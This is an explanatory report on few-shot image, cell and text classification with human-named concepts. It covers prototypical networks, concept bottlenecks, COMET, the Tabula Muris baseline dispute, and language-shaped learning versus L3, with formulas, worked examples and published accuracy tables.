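# Few-shot learning through human-named concepts: accuracy and explanation

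## Few-shot classification and models that predict through concepts

Few-shot classification is a machine-learning task in which a model sorts new examples into classes given only a few labelled examples of each, often one or five. Ordinary deep networks need hundreds or thousands of examples per class, which nobody has for a rare bird or a newly described cell type. Most few-shot models turn each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compare the embeddings of new and labelled examples. These numbers usually mean nothing to a person. A smaller family of models compares examples along dimensions that people can name, such as the shape of a beak, the function of a group of genes, or a phrase from a written description. Supporters of these models claim that named dimensions raise accuracy when examples are scarce and let a person see why the model chose one class over another.

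### One task with five birds

In an N-way K-shot task, a model must classify examples from N new classes, given K labelled examples of each. For example, a 5-way 1-shot task might use five species of bird that did not appear in the model's training data. The model receives a support set of one labelled photograph per species and a query set of unlabelled photographs of the same species, and must assign each query photograph to one of the five. Random guessing gets 1/N of the answers right on average, so the baseline for 5-way accuracy is 20%.

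Accuracy on a single task is weak evidence of how well a method works, since five sparrows are far harder to tell apart than a sparrow, a pelican and three other unlike birds. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, therefore average accuracy over 600 random tasks, each with 16 query photographs per species. Some noise remains even in such averages. Zarei and Komeili (2022), in *Interpretable Few-shot Learning with Online Attribute Selection*, report 95% intervals of about one percentage point either way for 1-shot bird tasks, so a half-point gap between two methods is little evidence that one is better.

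The test species must be absent from training. The model may have trained on many photographs of a hundred other species, but it carries over to the new task only a way of comparing birds.

*Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) proposed teaching a model to compare by training it on tasks like those in the test. The procedure picks five of the training species at random, sets aside one photograph of each as a practice support set, and draws other photographs of the same species as practice queries. The model classifies the queries, and the procedure adjusts the model's weights to reduce the errors. It then repeats these steps with another five species. Each round is called an episode, and Chen and colleagues ran 60,000 episodes for 1-shot tasks. A model trained this way over many small tasks is called a meta-learner.

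### Prototypical networks, worked by hand

The simplest meta-learner in wide use is the prototypical network of Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*. The concept-based learners described below start from it, so it is worth having in full. A neural network f turns each photograph x into an embedding f(x). The class prototype of species k is the average embedding of its support examples S_k:

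$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_i \in S_k} f(x_i)$$

For a query x, the model measures the distance d from f(x) to every prototype and converts the distances into probabilities with a softmax, which makes near prototypes likely and far ones unlikely:

$$p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{e^{-d(f(x),\,c_k)}}{\sum_{k'} e^{-d(f(x),\,c_{k'})}}$$

Two coordinates are enough to show the arithmetic, though real embeddings have tens to thousands. In this example, a 3-way 2-shot task uses squared Euclidean distance, and the query's embedding is (1.5, 1.5).

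| Species | Support embeddings | Prototype | Squared distance to query | e to the minus distance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | (0, 2) and (2, 2) | (1, 2) | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.867 |
| Crow | (3, 0) and (3, 2) | (3, 1) | 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5 | 0.082 | 0.117 |
| Grackle | (−1, 0) and (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 2.25 + 2.25 = 4.5 | 0.011 | 0.016 |

The model predicts "raven". If that is correct, the loss for this query is −ln 0.867, or about 0.14. Training reduces such losses over many episodes by changing only the embedding f, since the averaging and the softmax have no parameters to learn.

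The distance column also gives a sort of reason for the answer. The vertical coordinate adds 0.25 to the distance for both raven and crow, so crow is farther away only because of the horizontal coordinate. In an ordinary prototypical network, nobody knows what that coordinate measures, because training shaped it only to separate species. If it measured beak thickness, the table would contain an explanation, say that the beak is too thin for a crow. Named concepts are appealing because they could provide such explanations, but labeling a column "beak thickness" does not ensure that its numbers depend on the beak.

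Two design choices mattered a good deal. Snell and colleagues found that squared Euclidean distance clearly beat the cosine similarity then in common use. They connect this to the fact that the mean is the point with the smallest total squared distance to a set of examples. They also found it better to train on harder tasks than those in the test. On miniImageNet, a set of 100 everyday object classes, their network reached 49.4% on 5-way 1-shot tasks after training on 30-way episodes. *Learning to Compare* (Sung, Yang and colleagues, 2017) reports 46.1% for the same network when the training episodes were also 5-way. This difference of about three points, from the training recipe alone, is as large as some of the gaps that researchers credit to new methods.

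### The other unstructured learners

Prototypical networks are an unstructured learner, meaning one whose internal features have no tie to concepts that people have named. Comparisons with concept-based models tend to include the same few others:

- Matching networks, from Vinyals and colleagues, compare the query with each support example and add up the support labels, weighted by similarity.
- Relation networks, from Sung and colleagues, replace the fixed distance with a second small network that learns to score how well a query matches a class.
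- MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, learns starting weights that a few training steps on the support set can adapt to a new task.
- MetaOptNet, from Lee, Maji and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization*, learns an embedding on which a linear classifier, fitted afresh to each support set, works well.
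- DeepEMD, from Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *DeepEMD*, measures the distance between two images by the cheapest way of matching the regions of one to the regions of the other.
- Fine-tuning trains an ordinary classifier on the training classes, freezes its features and fits a new final layer to the support set.

Fine-tuning is often stronger than it looks. Chen and colleagues compared several of these methods under the same conditions and found that the gaps between them shrank as the backbone (the network that computes the embedding) got deeper. A version of fine-tuning with a cosine-based final layer was competitive with the meta-learners. So when a concept-based model outperforms these methods, the depth of the backbone is one of the first things to check.

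### The concept bottleneck

The concept bottleneck is the strictest of several ways to use named concepts in a model. A concept predictor g takes the input x and produces one score per named concept, and a label predictor f predicts the class from those scores alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)). *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with knee x-rays, where g scores ten clinical variables, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space, and f turns the ten scores into a grade of arthritis. Systems from 2009 already recognised faces and animals through attributes, but end-to-end neural networks later overtook them in accuracy.

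The design is useful because f predicts from the concept scores alone. Suppose a radiologist notices that the model has scored an image artefact as a bone spur. She can intervene by setting that score to zero and letting f predict again. If f also had access to the raw x-ray, she could not correct that concept in isolation, because the same information could still reach the prediction through the image.

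Concept scores can be soft or hard. Soft scores are numbers between 0 and 1, while hard scores are either 1 (yes) or 0 (no). *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) obtains hard scores by thresholding soft scores at 0.5, so 0.97, 0.52 and 0.10 become 1, 1 and 0. This discards the difference between a confident yes and a marginal one. Researchers disagree about whether that difference reflects uncertainty about the concept or carries other information.

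There are also three ways to train the two stages, which Koh and colleagues compare:

- Independent training teaches f from the true concept labels and g separately, so at test time f receives imperfect scores of a kind it never trained on.
- Sequential training removes that mismatch by training g first and then teaching f from g's actual outputs.
- Joint training minimises the classification loss plus λ times the concept loss, all at once.

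With a small λ, the scores can drift from their named concepts where that helps classification. At λ = 0, the concept labels have no influence and the model is an ordinary network. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), independent training keeps the scores closest to their human meaning but tends to be less accurate. But in Koh and colleagues' bird experiment, independent training did no worse than sequential training, with 24.0% error against 24.3%.

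These models can't handle few-shot tasks as they stand, because a label predictor f fitted to a fixed list of species has no output for a new one. Zarei and Komeili keep the concept predictor but replace f with the rule from a prototypical network. They average the predicted attributes over each new species' support photographs and assign a query to the species with the nearest average. The columns in the worked example now correspond to named attributes, and there can be up to 312 of them.

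### Three things that go by the name of concept

Papers in this field use "concept" for quite different objects, and the differences decide who has to label what.

In some work, a concept is a part of the input. *Concept Learners for Few-Shot Learning* (Cao, Brbić and Leskovec, 2020), which introduces a model called COMET, represents each concept by a concept mask, a binary vector that selects the input features belonging to it. For data on gene activity, the mask for a biological function selects the genes listed under that function in the Gene Ontology, a public catalogue. The same list applies to every cell, so nobody has to label individual examples in training or at test time. In photographs, the beak is in a different place each time, so a person or an automatic detector has to locate the parts in every image, including the test images. Zarei and Komeili count this among the method's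 main limitations. A mask also specifies only where the evidence comes from, so it can support the statement "the beak resembles a raven's" but cannot describe the beak as "thick" or "curved".

An attribute is a yes-or-no property of an example that can be named in words, such as "has black wings". Training requires attribute labels for the training images, or at least for the training species. Test images don't need these labels because the model predicts the attributes, though it may predict them badly for a species it wasn't trained on.

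The third kind of concept is a text description, which can be anything from a phrase to a full sentence. If the text only helps to shape the embedding during training, test images need no text, but if the model compares images with text directly, somebody must describe each new class at test time. Snell and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which a class has no example images and its prototype comes from a vector of class information, which can be learned from raw text. A model that has already learned to match images with text can also score a photograph against a phrase like "a thick black beak". This avoids labelling individual images, though a person or a language model still has to choose the phrases.

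### The bird dataset

The Caltech-UCSD Birds 200-2011 dataset, or CUB, offers all three. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with about 60 photographs for most species. Wah, Branson and colleagues describe in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* how they collected the images from Flickr and paid online workers to annotate them. The workers marked the position and visibility of 15 parts in each image, and the final location of each part is the median of five workers' clicks. They also recorded 312 binary attributes in 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. Other researchers later added ten one-sentence descriptions per image, according to Labelbox's *Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB-200-2011) Dataset* page.

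CUB is also the standard visual benchmark for concept bottlenecks, according to *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026). Most bottleneck studies use a reduced version by Koh and colleagues, which has 112 attributes and uses a majority vote to give every photograph of a species the same labels. This report later discusses how far those labels can be trusted.

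For few-shot work, researchers divide the species in CUB, rather than the photographs, into 100 for training, 50 for validation (choosing settings) and 50 for testing. Fifty test species allow more than two million different sets of five for 5-way tasks. Researchers agree on this ratio, but there is no official list of which species go where, as *Few-Shot Classification with Feature Map Reconstruction Networks* (2020) points out, so accuracies from different papers do not always refer to the same birds. That paper's method performed equally well on two of the lists in use. More seriously, Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that some CUB images also appear in ImageNet, the collection on which many vision networks are trained before being adapted to birds. Those networks may therefore have already seen some of the test species.

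### Two questions and four views

Named concepts can make a model more accurate without explaining its decisions, or the reverse. Koh and colleagues compared three networks on ordinary classification of all 200 species with full training data. A standard network had an error rate of 17.5%. A network that also predicted the attributes, but did not use those predictions to identify the species, had an error rate of 16.2%. A jointly trained bottleneck, which identifies the species only from its predicted attributes, had an error rate of 19.9%. Only the bottleneck, the least accurate of the three, lets a person change the predicted species by correcting an attribute. Even the bottleneck may not explain its decisions, because its attribute scores can carry information about the species that the attribute names do not describe, a problem known as leakage.

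The trade-off between accuracy and explanation might be different with only a few examples per class, and researchers disagree about it. Some hold that concept dimensions improve both, because they supply structure that a model cannot learn from a handful of examples. Others would use concepts to guide training but not to make the decision. Defenders of the bottleneck accept some loss of accuracy in exchange for predictions that a person can inspect and correct. Sceptics argue that splitting the input into pieces or combining several predictors would help about as much, so the names do not produce the gain.

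## The view that concept dimensions improve both accuracy and explanation

Cao and colleagues, who built COMET, argue that working through named concepts makes a few-shot model more accurate and lets people see the reasons for its predictions. They start from how people learn. Someone who meets a new species of bird already knows what a beak, a wing and a belly are, so they can notice at a single look that this bird's beak is nearly round. Asked later how they recognised it, they can point to the beak. An ordinary meta-learner has no such parts to reuse, because its embedding may mix beak, wing and background in every coordinate. Cao and colleagues think this structure is what few-shot learning has been missing. They had reason to look for something missing, since Chen and colleagues had recently found that plain fine-tuning performed about as well as the meta-learners.

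The idea of learning new things from familiar parts predates COMET. In 2011 and 2015, Lake and colleagues recognised handwritten characters by treating each one as a combination of pen strokes. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Few-shot Learning by Exploiting Visual Concepts within CNNs*, looked for reusable parts in photographs. They took an image network trained on other kinds of object, clustered its intermediate features over a handful of images of the new kinds, and called the cluster centres visual concepts. Nobody named these concepts in advance, and one could see that a centre stood for, say, a sofa cushion or a bicycle wheel only by looking at the image patches closest to it. COMET instead starts with a given set of concepts and requires the model to use them. Cao and colleagues also wanted a method that would work in biology, where nobody can identify a cell's attributes by looking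 at it, as one can with a bird.

### How COMET works

COMET is roughly a prototypical network that runs once per concept and adds up the results:

1. The concept mask m⁽ʲ⁾ sets to zero every input feature outside concept j. For the beak, only the area around the beak remains.
2. An embedding function f⁽ʲ⁾, which Cao and colleagues call a concept learner, turns what remains into a list of numbers.
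3. The average of these embeddings over the support examples of species k is a concept prototype, such as the average raven beak.
4. For a query, COMET measures the distance from its beak to each species' beak prototype, does the same for every other concept, and adds up the distances for each species.
5. A softmax turns the totals into probabilities.

In symbols, with ∘ for multiplication feature by feature:

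$$c_k^{(j)} = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_i \in S_k} f^{(j)}(x_i \circ m^{(j)})$$

$$p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{e^{-\sum_j d(f^{(j)}(x \circ m^{(j)}),\,c_k^{(j)})}}{\sum_{k'} e^{-\sum_j d(f^{(j)}(x \circ m^{(j)}),\,c_{k'}^{(j)})}}$$

Training runs in episodes and minimises the same loss as before. Here is a made-up query with two candidate species and three concepts:

| Concept | Distance to raven prototype | Distance to crow prototype | Raven's advantage |
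|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Wing | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Whole photograph | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Total | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.2 |

The model gives raven a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−1.2)), or about 77%. The last column shows that the beak accounts for the whole margin, while the wing and the overall impression cancel out. Each row has a label that somebody chose beforehand, unlike the coordinates of an ordinary prototypical network. Cao and colleagues turn the distances into importance scores for each concept. They also sort photographs by how close a given part is to its prototype. The photographs closest to a species' belly prototype show the belly clearly, while the most distant ones show little of it, so the sorting can help find parts that are hidden or wrongly marked.

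Even if the network uses each concept as labelled, the labels have limits. On every dataset, COMET deliberately includes a concept whose mask selects the entire input, which is the "whole photograph" row. This concept keeps information that the named parts leave out, but it also includes the background. When Cao and colleagues sorted photographs by it, the results often had similar surroundings rather than similar birds. COMET also substitutes this concept for any part that is not visible, so when a bird's tail is hidden, its "tail" distance is not based on the tail.

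For birds, the concept learners share one convolutional network, which processes the full photograph once before the masks divide the resulting feature map into parts. Cao and colleagues found this much faster than masking the photograph first, and about as accurate. But each cell of the feature map also reflects some surrounding pixels, so the features for the beak may include some information from the face.

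COMET is mathematically close to an ordinary prototypical network. If the distances are squared Euclidean, adding them up across concepts gives the squared distance between two long vectors, each made by joining the concept embeddings end to end. Feng and Tong (2023), in *Concept Discovery for Fast Adaptation*, use this to rewrite COMET as a linear classifier on the joined vector. COMET differs from an ordinary prototypical network because each coordinate of its embedding, except in the whole-input part, can use only features from its own concept.

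### Where the masks come from

Cao and colleagues tested COMET on birds, cells and news articles, and took the concepts from a different place each time.

For CUB, they drew a box of fixed size around each of the 15 parts that the online workers had marked.

For cells, they built a new benchmark from Tabula Muris, an atlas of mouse cells that records how active each gene is in each cell. The benchmark covers 105,960 cells of 124 types from 23 organs. They kept the 2,866 genes whose activity varied most, out of 23,341, and took their masks from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of gene functions arranged from broad to narrow. They chose the 190 terms on its third level that had at least 64 genes. They used 15 organs for training, four for validation and four for testing (the large intestine, marrow, pancreas and tongue). A model therefore has to recognise cell types from organs that were not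 in its training data, much as a biologist with a new tissue sample would want.

For news articles from the Reuters collection, the 126 concepts are hypernyms, or more general words, from the dictionary database WordNet. "Bird" is a hypernym of "raven", so a "bird" mask would select words such as "raven" and "crow". Reuters is the weakest of the three tests in one respect, because Cao and colleagues set aside only five topics for testing. Every 5-way task therefore contains the same five topics, and the 600 test tasks differ only in their articles. The small error margins do not show how the results would vary with other topics.

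### Results on birds, cells and news

The table gives average 5-way accuracy in per cent, with the best competing method in brackets:

| Method | CUB, 1-shot | CUB, 5-shot | Tabula Muris, 1-shot | Tabula Muris, 5-shot | Reuters, 1-shot | Reuters, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | 57.1 | 76.1 | 64.5 | 82.5 | 58.3 | 75.1 |
| Best baseline | 64.0 (DeepEMD) | 81.1 (DeepEMD) | 73.6 (MetaOptNet) | 85.4 (MetaOptNet) | 62.1 (MetaOptNet) | 77.8 (MetaOptNet) |
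| COMET | 67.9 | 85.3 | 79.4 | 91.7 | 71.5 | 89.8 |

COMET has the highest accuracy in every column. At one shot, it beats the best baseline by 3.9, 5.8 and 9.4 percentage points, and the prototypical network by 10.8, 14.9 and 13.2. Cao and colleagues report gains of 6–15%, which are the same leads over the best baseline expressed as a percentage of its accuracy. These results appear to support their position strongly, because the gains are large compared with the margins of error, they occur in three unrelated fields, and COMET is also the easiest of the models to interpret.

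The bird results partly depend on the backbone, as Chen and colleagues' work would suggest. The table uses a network with four convolutional layers. With six layers, COMET reached 72.2% at one shot and 87.6% at five, while the prototypical network reached 66.4% and 82.0%. The two extra layers cut COMET's one-shot lead over the prototypical network from 10.8 points to 5.8. But its lead over the best baseline grew slightly, from 3.9 points to 5.4, because DeepEMD gained little from the extra depth.

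Cao and colleagues also added concepts a few at a time. With only the whole-input concept, COMET is a prototypical network. They then added bird parts, starting with those most often visible, and accuracy kept rising. Adding just the beak improved one-shot accuracy by about 10% of its previous value with a four-layer network, and by 3.8% with a six-layer one. On Tabula Muris, eight randomly chosen gene functions were enough to beat every baseline, and 1,500 overlapping terms from all levels of the Gene Ontology gave slightly higher accuracy than 190 did. COMET doesn't seem to need a carefully pruned list of concepts, which is convenient for users. However, further tests with ensembles, random masks and automatically found landmarks raise the question of how much the meaning of the concepts matters.

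### The Tabula Muris baselines were too low

The 15-point gain on cells does not hold up. Yao, Zhang and Finn (2021), in *Meta-Learning with Fewer Tasks through Task Interpolation*, used the same benchmark for another purpose. They were testing a way to create extra training tasks by blending existing ones, and they built their cell tasks with COMET's published code. Their plain baselines, without any blending, were much better than the ones that Cao and colleagues had reported:

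| Method | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network, as Cao and colleagues report it | 64.5 | 82.5 |
| Prototypical network, as Yao and colleagues report it | 80.0 | 89.2 |
| MAML, as Cao and colleagues report it | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| MAML, as Yao and colleagues report it | 79.1 | 88.6 |
| COMET, as Cao and colleagues report it | 79.4 | 91.7 |

Yao and colleagues give two reasons. First, they switched the network from training mode to evaluation mode for the test. In training mode, a network with dropout randomly turns off some of its units, which helps it learn but adds noise to its answers. Second, they let MAML take five adaptation steps on each new task, while the released code allowed only one. They also trained for up to 10,000 iterations, while Cao and colleagues report 1,000 episodes.

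Against the stronger baseline, COMET's published score shows no advantage at one shot and a 2.5-point lead at five. With blended tasks, the prototypical network reached 81.9% and 90.1%, so an unstructured learner now has the better one-shot score. Yao and colleagues did not run COMET itself under the new conditions, and evaluation mode might well have raised its score too, so the size of its gain on cells is unknown. Later few-shot work has adopted the higher baseline, and *ProtoDiff* (2023) lists the prototypical network at 80.03% and 89.20%. Yao and colleagues did not use CUB or Reuters, so for now their results give no reason to revise the other four columns of the main table, but the same check on Reuters would be useful to anyone relying on the gains there.

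Research on labelling cells has since moved towards testing frozen embeddings with probes, small classifiers trained on a few labelled cells. *Graph-structured joint-embedding prediction for single-cell transcriptomics* (2026) takes these labelled cells from the same dataset as the test cells, so the model no longer has to generalise from one organ to another.

Artificial data give a cleaner test of whether the right grouping helps, because the researcher knows the groups. Feng and Tong generated classes from separate clusters of hidden variables and gave COMET the cluster each feature belonged to. With 10 clusters, COMET reached 81.6% at one shot, against 70.8% for the prototypical network, and 92.7% against 87.2% at five shots. With 100 clusters, the one-shot figures were 83.6% and 72.0%. The margins of error are wide, at four to six points for the one-shot results, but COMET scored higher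 in every comparison. When data do come in independent parts, a model given those parts learns more from the same few examples. These clusters had no names, though, and a version of COMET that had to find them still reached 78.8% at one shot with 10 clusters.

### Why fewer dimensions can help when examples are few

A short calculation shows how the choice of dimensions can matter so much. It is an illustration and not a model of COMET.

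Suppose that a model has to tell two species apart. Their embeddings scatter around two means, separated by a vector δ, with the same noise variance σ² in each of D dimensions. Each prototype is the average of K examples. For a query from the first species, define the gap as its squared distance to the wrong prototype minus its squared distance to the right one, so that the model answers correctly whenever the gap is positive. The gap has mean |δ|² and variance

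$$4|\delta|^2\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1}{K}\right) + \frac{8D\sigma^4}{K} + \frac{4D\sigma^4}{K^2}$$

The first term comes from noise along the line between the two species. The other two arise because each prototype averages only K examples and is therefore noisy. Every dimension adds to these two terms, even those in which the species do not differ, and both terms shrink as K grows.

Take |δ|² = 25, σ = 1 and D = 100. At one shot, the variance is 200 + 800 + 400 = 1,400, and its square root is about 37. The mean of 25 is then only 0.67 standard deviations above zero, and a normal approximation gives an accuracy of 75%. The table compares this with two shorter sets of dimensions:

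| Dimensions | Share of \|δ\|² that they hold | 1-shot | 5-shot | 10-shot | Unlimited examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | all | 75% | 93% | 96% | 99% |
| 10 | all | 92% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | half | 80% | 92% | 94% | 96% |

Ten dimensions that hold all the signal raise accuracy by 17 points at one shot, but by almost nothing once examples are plentiful. The bottom row is more relevant in practice because real concept lists are incomplete. Its ten dimensions have lost half of the squared distance between the species, yet they still beat the full hundred at one shot. The two are about level at four shots, and the full set is ahead from five onwards. A concept-based model can therefore be more accurate than its rival at one shot and less accurate with more examples, so judging it on one-shot results alone is risky.

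The names of the dimensions appear nowhere in the formula. Ten anonymous dimensions with the same signal would do exactly as well.

But somebody has to find those ten dimensions, and I think this is where the best argument for names lies.

With one photograph per species, a model cannot estimate which of a hundred dimensions distinguish the species. A birdwatcher can say beforehand that beaks matter and branches do not, but only if those dimensions have names.

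The calculation fits COMET less well than a short list of attributes, because COMET's joined vector is much longer than the embedding of a prototypical network. If each of 190 gene functions has 64 coordinates, the width Yao and colleagues give for the cell network, the vector has more than 12,000, so COMET's advantage cannot come from having fewer coordinates. Extra dimensions do help if they add signal. Using two independent blocks of ten dimensions instead of one, each with |δ|² = 25, raises one-shot accuracy from 92% to 98%. That is closer to what happened when Cao and colleagues added bird parts. It would also explain why COMET's lead over the prototypical network shrinks only from 10.8 points to 9.2 between one shot and five on CUB, and grows on Reuters. If the gain came only from dropping noisy dimensions, it should shrink much faster.

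### What the published theory adds

Tianshi Cao, Law and Fidler (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Number of Shots in Few-Shot Learning*, study the same gap between squared distances. (Kaidi Cao, of COMET, is a different researcher.) They find the same mean, put an upper limit on the variance, and derive a guaranteed minimum accuracy, which rises with the number of shots but soon levels off. They also argue from learning theory that an embedding for 1-shot tasks should occupy fewer dimensions than one for 10-shot tasks. Two prototypes define a flat boundary between two classes, and the number of examples needed to place that boundary grows in proportion to the number of dimensions the embeddings actually occupy. A network they trained on 10-shot tasks did nine points worse on 1-shot tasks than one trained on 1-shot tasks.

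After training, their remedy keeps only the directions in which the class averages differ a lot and members of the same class differ little. It uses no concepts, so learners without concept dimensions can also benefit from having fewer dimensions, at least where the training classes are a good guide to the new ones.

*When predict can also explain* (2024) covers a related case, in which a representation contains all the right variables plus extra dimensions of pure noise. The few-shot error rises with the amount of noise, so a complete representation can still be poor for one-shot learning. The error falls to zero as examples accumulate.

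*Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2024) applies a theory of few-shot error by Sorscher and colleagues to brain scans and deep networks. Across most layers of the networks, accuracy improved because the examples of each class spread over more dimensions. In the brain, it improved because the centres of the classes lay further apart. The network result is consistent with the calculation above, where extra dimensions hurt because each one adds noise. If the total noise Dσ² is instead held fixed at V, the term 8Dσ⁴/K becomes 8V²/(DK), which falls as D grows. A short concept list therefore helps only if it also leaves out some of the noise.

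*A Theoretical design of Concept Sets* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2024) is the work that deals most directly with concepts. It defines a concept as a function that gives each input a score between 0 and 1, and it sets two conditions for a set of concepts. With few training examples, a model that uses the set must outperform one that uses the original embedding. With many examples, each added concept must still reduce the error. Neither condition requires the concepts to have names. The paper connects concepts to people by openly assuming that the notions people find useful for a task will also be useful to a machine-learning model, and it treats this assumption as something to test.

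Their main theorem concerns linear models with squared error. Let d be the number of dimensions of the original embedding, |C| the number of concepts and n the number of training examples. Let ε measure the part of the true rule that the concepts cannot express. The expected error R_C of the concept model then depends on the error R_b of the baseline:

$$R_C = \left(1 - n\,\frac{d-|C|}{(d+2)(d-1)}\right)R_b + n\left(\frac{1}{d} + \frac{d-n}{(d+2)(d-1)}\right)\varepsilon$$

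The first term is smaller for smaller concept sets. The second is the error from leaving something out, and it grows with the number of examples. The bottom row of the table above shows the same tradeoff. However, the formula is not a reliable measure of the size of the benefit. Suppose a single concept captures the entire rule and there is one noise-free example. A model fitted to the concept score would recover the rule exactly, but the formula still gives it almost the full error of the baseline.

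Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar checked the prediction on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten everyday classes. They asked the language model GPT-4 for candidate concepts and scored each photograph against them with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The baseline was a linear classifier on CLIP's own embedding. Over ten runs, sets of fewer than 100 concepts did best with few examples, and sets of more than 200 did best with many. Their method for building a set therefore drops any concept whose score hardly varies between images, keeps a new one only if it lowers the error on held-out data, and prunes more heavily when examples are scarce.

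Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar also found a benefit that depends on being able to read the list of concepts. In one experiment, most of the cats in the training photographs were indoors and most of the dogs outdoors, so a classifier could tell them apart by the setting. They checked by hand that no concept described the surroundings, which would have been impossible with 512 unnamed coordinates. The concept model then did better than the original embedding on test photographs that broke the pattern, and its advantage grew as the training set became more lopsided.

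All of this assumes that the concept scores are right. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar show that noise in one score shrinks that score's weight in a linear model and distorts the other weights. Learning the concepts also requires its own labels, a separate problem that *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) addresses. On CUB, the concepts may be hard to learn at all. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) tested several concept-based models on small training sets, and hybrid models, which do not rely on the concepts alone, generally had the best accuracy. But none of the models learned the bird attributes properly, and for about half of the images they got 15 or more attributes wrong, which is about as bad as guessing. The paper attributes this partly to ambiguous and mistaken labels in CUB. A model trained with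 concept labels can therefore have good accuracy and still describe the bird incorrectly.

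## The view that concepts should guide training and not carry the decision

In Koh and colleagues' bird experiment, the most accurate network learned to predict attributes during training but did not use them to choose the species. Some researchers think few-shot learners should treat concepts the same way. They agree with COMET's designers that parts, attributes and descriptions can teach a model things it can't learn from a handful of photographs. But they don't want the model to base its final decision on the named concepts, because the names may leave out something that distinguishes two species, and the model may get the named properties wrong.

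Information theory supports the worry about omissions. If a model computes concept scores C from an image X, the scores cannot hold more information about the class Y than the image does:

$$I(C;Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

This is inconclusive for few-shot learning, because the earlier calculation showed that a model can lose information and still become more accurate at one shot. Experiments can test whether this happens, most directly by comparing models that learn from the same written descriptions but use them differently.

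### L3 classifies through a sentence

Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017), in *Learning with Latent Language*, proposed a model called L3 that puts the whole decision through a description in words. It has an interpretation model, which gives the probability that an image fits a description, and a proposal model, which works like an image captioner. Both learn from training tasks that come with descriptions. A new task has no description, so L3 has to find one:

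1. The proposal model generates ten candidate descriptions from the support images.
2. The interpretation model scores every candidate against the support images, and L3 keeps the best.
3. The interpretation model scores the query against that one description.

With f(x) for the embedding of an image and h(w) for the embedding of a description, the last two steps are

$$\hat w = \arg\max_{w}\sum_i \log \sigma\big(h(w)^\top f(x_i)\big), \qquad p(\text{match}\mid x) = \sigma\big(h(\hat w)^\top f(x)\big)$$

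where σ turns a score into a probability. The support images affect the answer only through the chosen sentence.

Andreas and colleagues tested L3 on ShapeWorld, a collection of computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes. In each task, the model sees four pictures that fit a rule, such as a red square to the left of a circle, and must decide whether a fifth fits it. Guessing is right 50% of the time. A meta-learner without language reached 64% accuracy, L3 reached 70%, and L3 with the true description reached 78%. L3 was therefore eight points less accurate when it had to find the description itself, which is a fair measure of the errors that a bottleneck can add.

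"Learning with Latent Language" also tested a meta-learner that predicted descriptions during training and then discarded them. It scored 64%, no better than the version without language. On a second problem, working out a rule for editing words from five examples, this version scored 59%, the plain meta-learner 62%, and L3 76%. So the first evidence favoured letting descriptions carry the decision.

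Part of L3's advantage came from searching through many candidate sentences. On the validation tasks for word editing, L3 scored 66% with one candidate, the same as the model without language, and 80% with 100 candidates. It scored 75% with descriptions written by people, some of whom had said they didn't know what the rule was.

The sentences are less helpful as explanations than one might hope. On ShapeWorld they rarely matched the true description, even when the answer was right. Sometimes several descriptions fitted the pictures, and sometimes a partly correct one was enough, as when knowing that the rule involved a circle ruled out the query. Andreas and colleagues suggest that the sentences can still help people debug the model. The decision depended on the sentence, but another neural network interpreted it and may not have processed the words as a person would.

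### Language-shaped learning discards the sentence

Mu, Liang and Goodman (2019), in *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification*, thought the discarded-description model had failed because it used separate networks to embed the support and query images, and only the support network learned to predict language. The query network got no benefit from the descriptions and overfitted.

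Their alternative, language-shaped learning, is a prototypical network with a single embedding network and a second task during training. A decoder g receives the average embedding of a class and has to predict the words of its descriptions. The language loss is

$$L_{\text{language}}(\theta,\phi) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{J_n} \log g_\phi(w_j \mid \tilde c_n)$$

Here w_j is one of the J_n descriptions of class n, and c̃_n is the average embedding of that class's support and query images. Training minimises this loss together with the usual classification loss:

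$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\; L_{\text{class}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{language}}(\theta,\phi)$$

The embedding network has weights θ and the decoder has weights φ. Suppose the decoder gives the three words of "thick black beak" probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Their product is 0.36, so this description adds −ln 0.36, or about 1.02, to the language loss. Training can lower the loss by improving the decoder, or by changing the embedding network so that the raven's average embedding holds more information about its beak. After training, the decoder is discarded and the improved embedding network is kept. The model can then classify a new species without a description, by comparing embeddings as any prototypical network does.

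Mu and colleagues then ran all three approaches themselves. The Birds column is 5-way 1-shot accuracy on CUB with a four-layer network:

| Model | Role of language | ShapeWorld | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | None | 60.6 | 58.0 |
| L3 | Carries the decision | 66.6 | 54.0 |
| Language-shaped learning | Training only | 67.3 | 61.2 |

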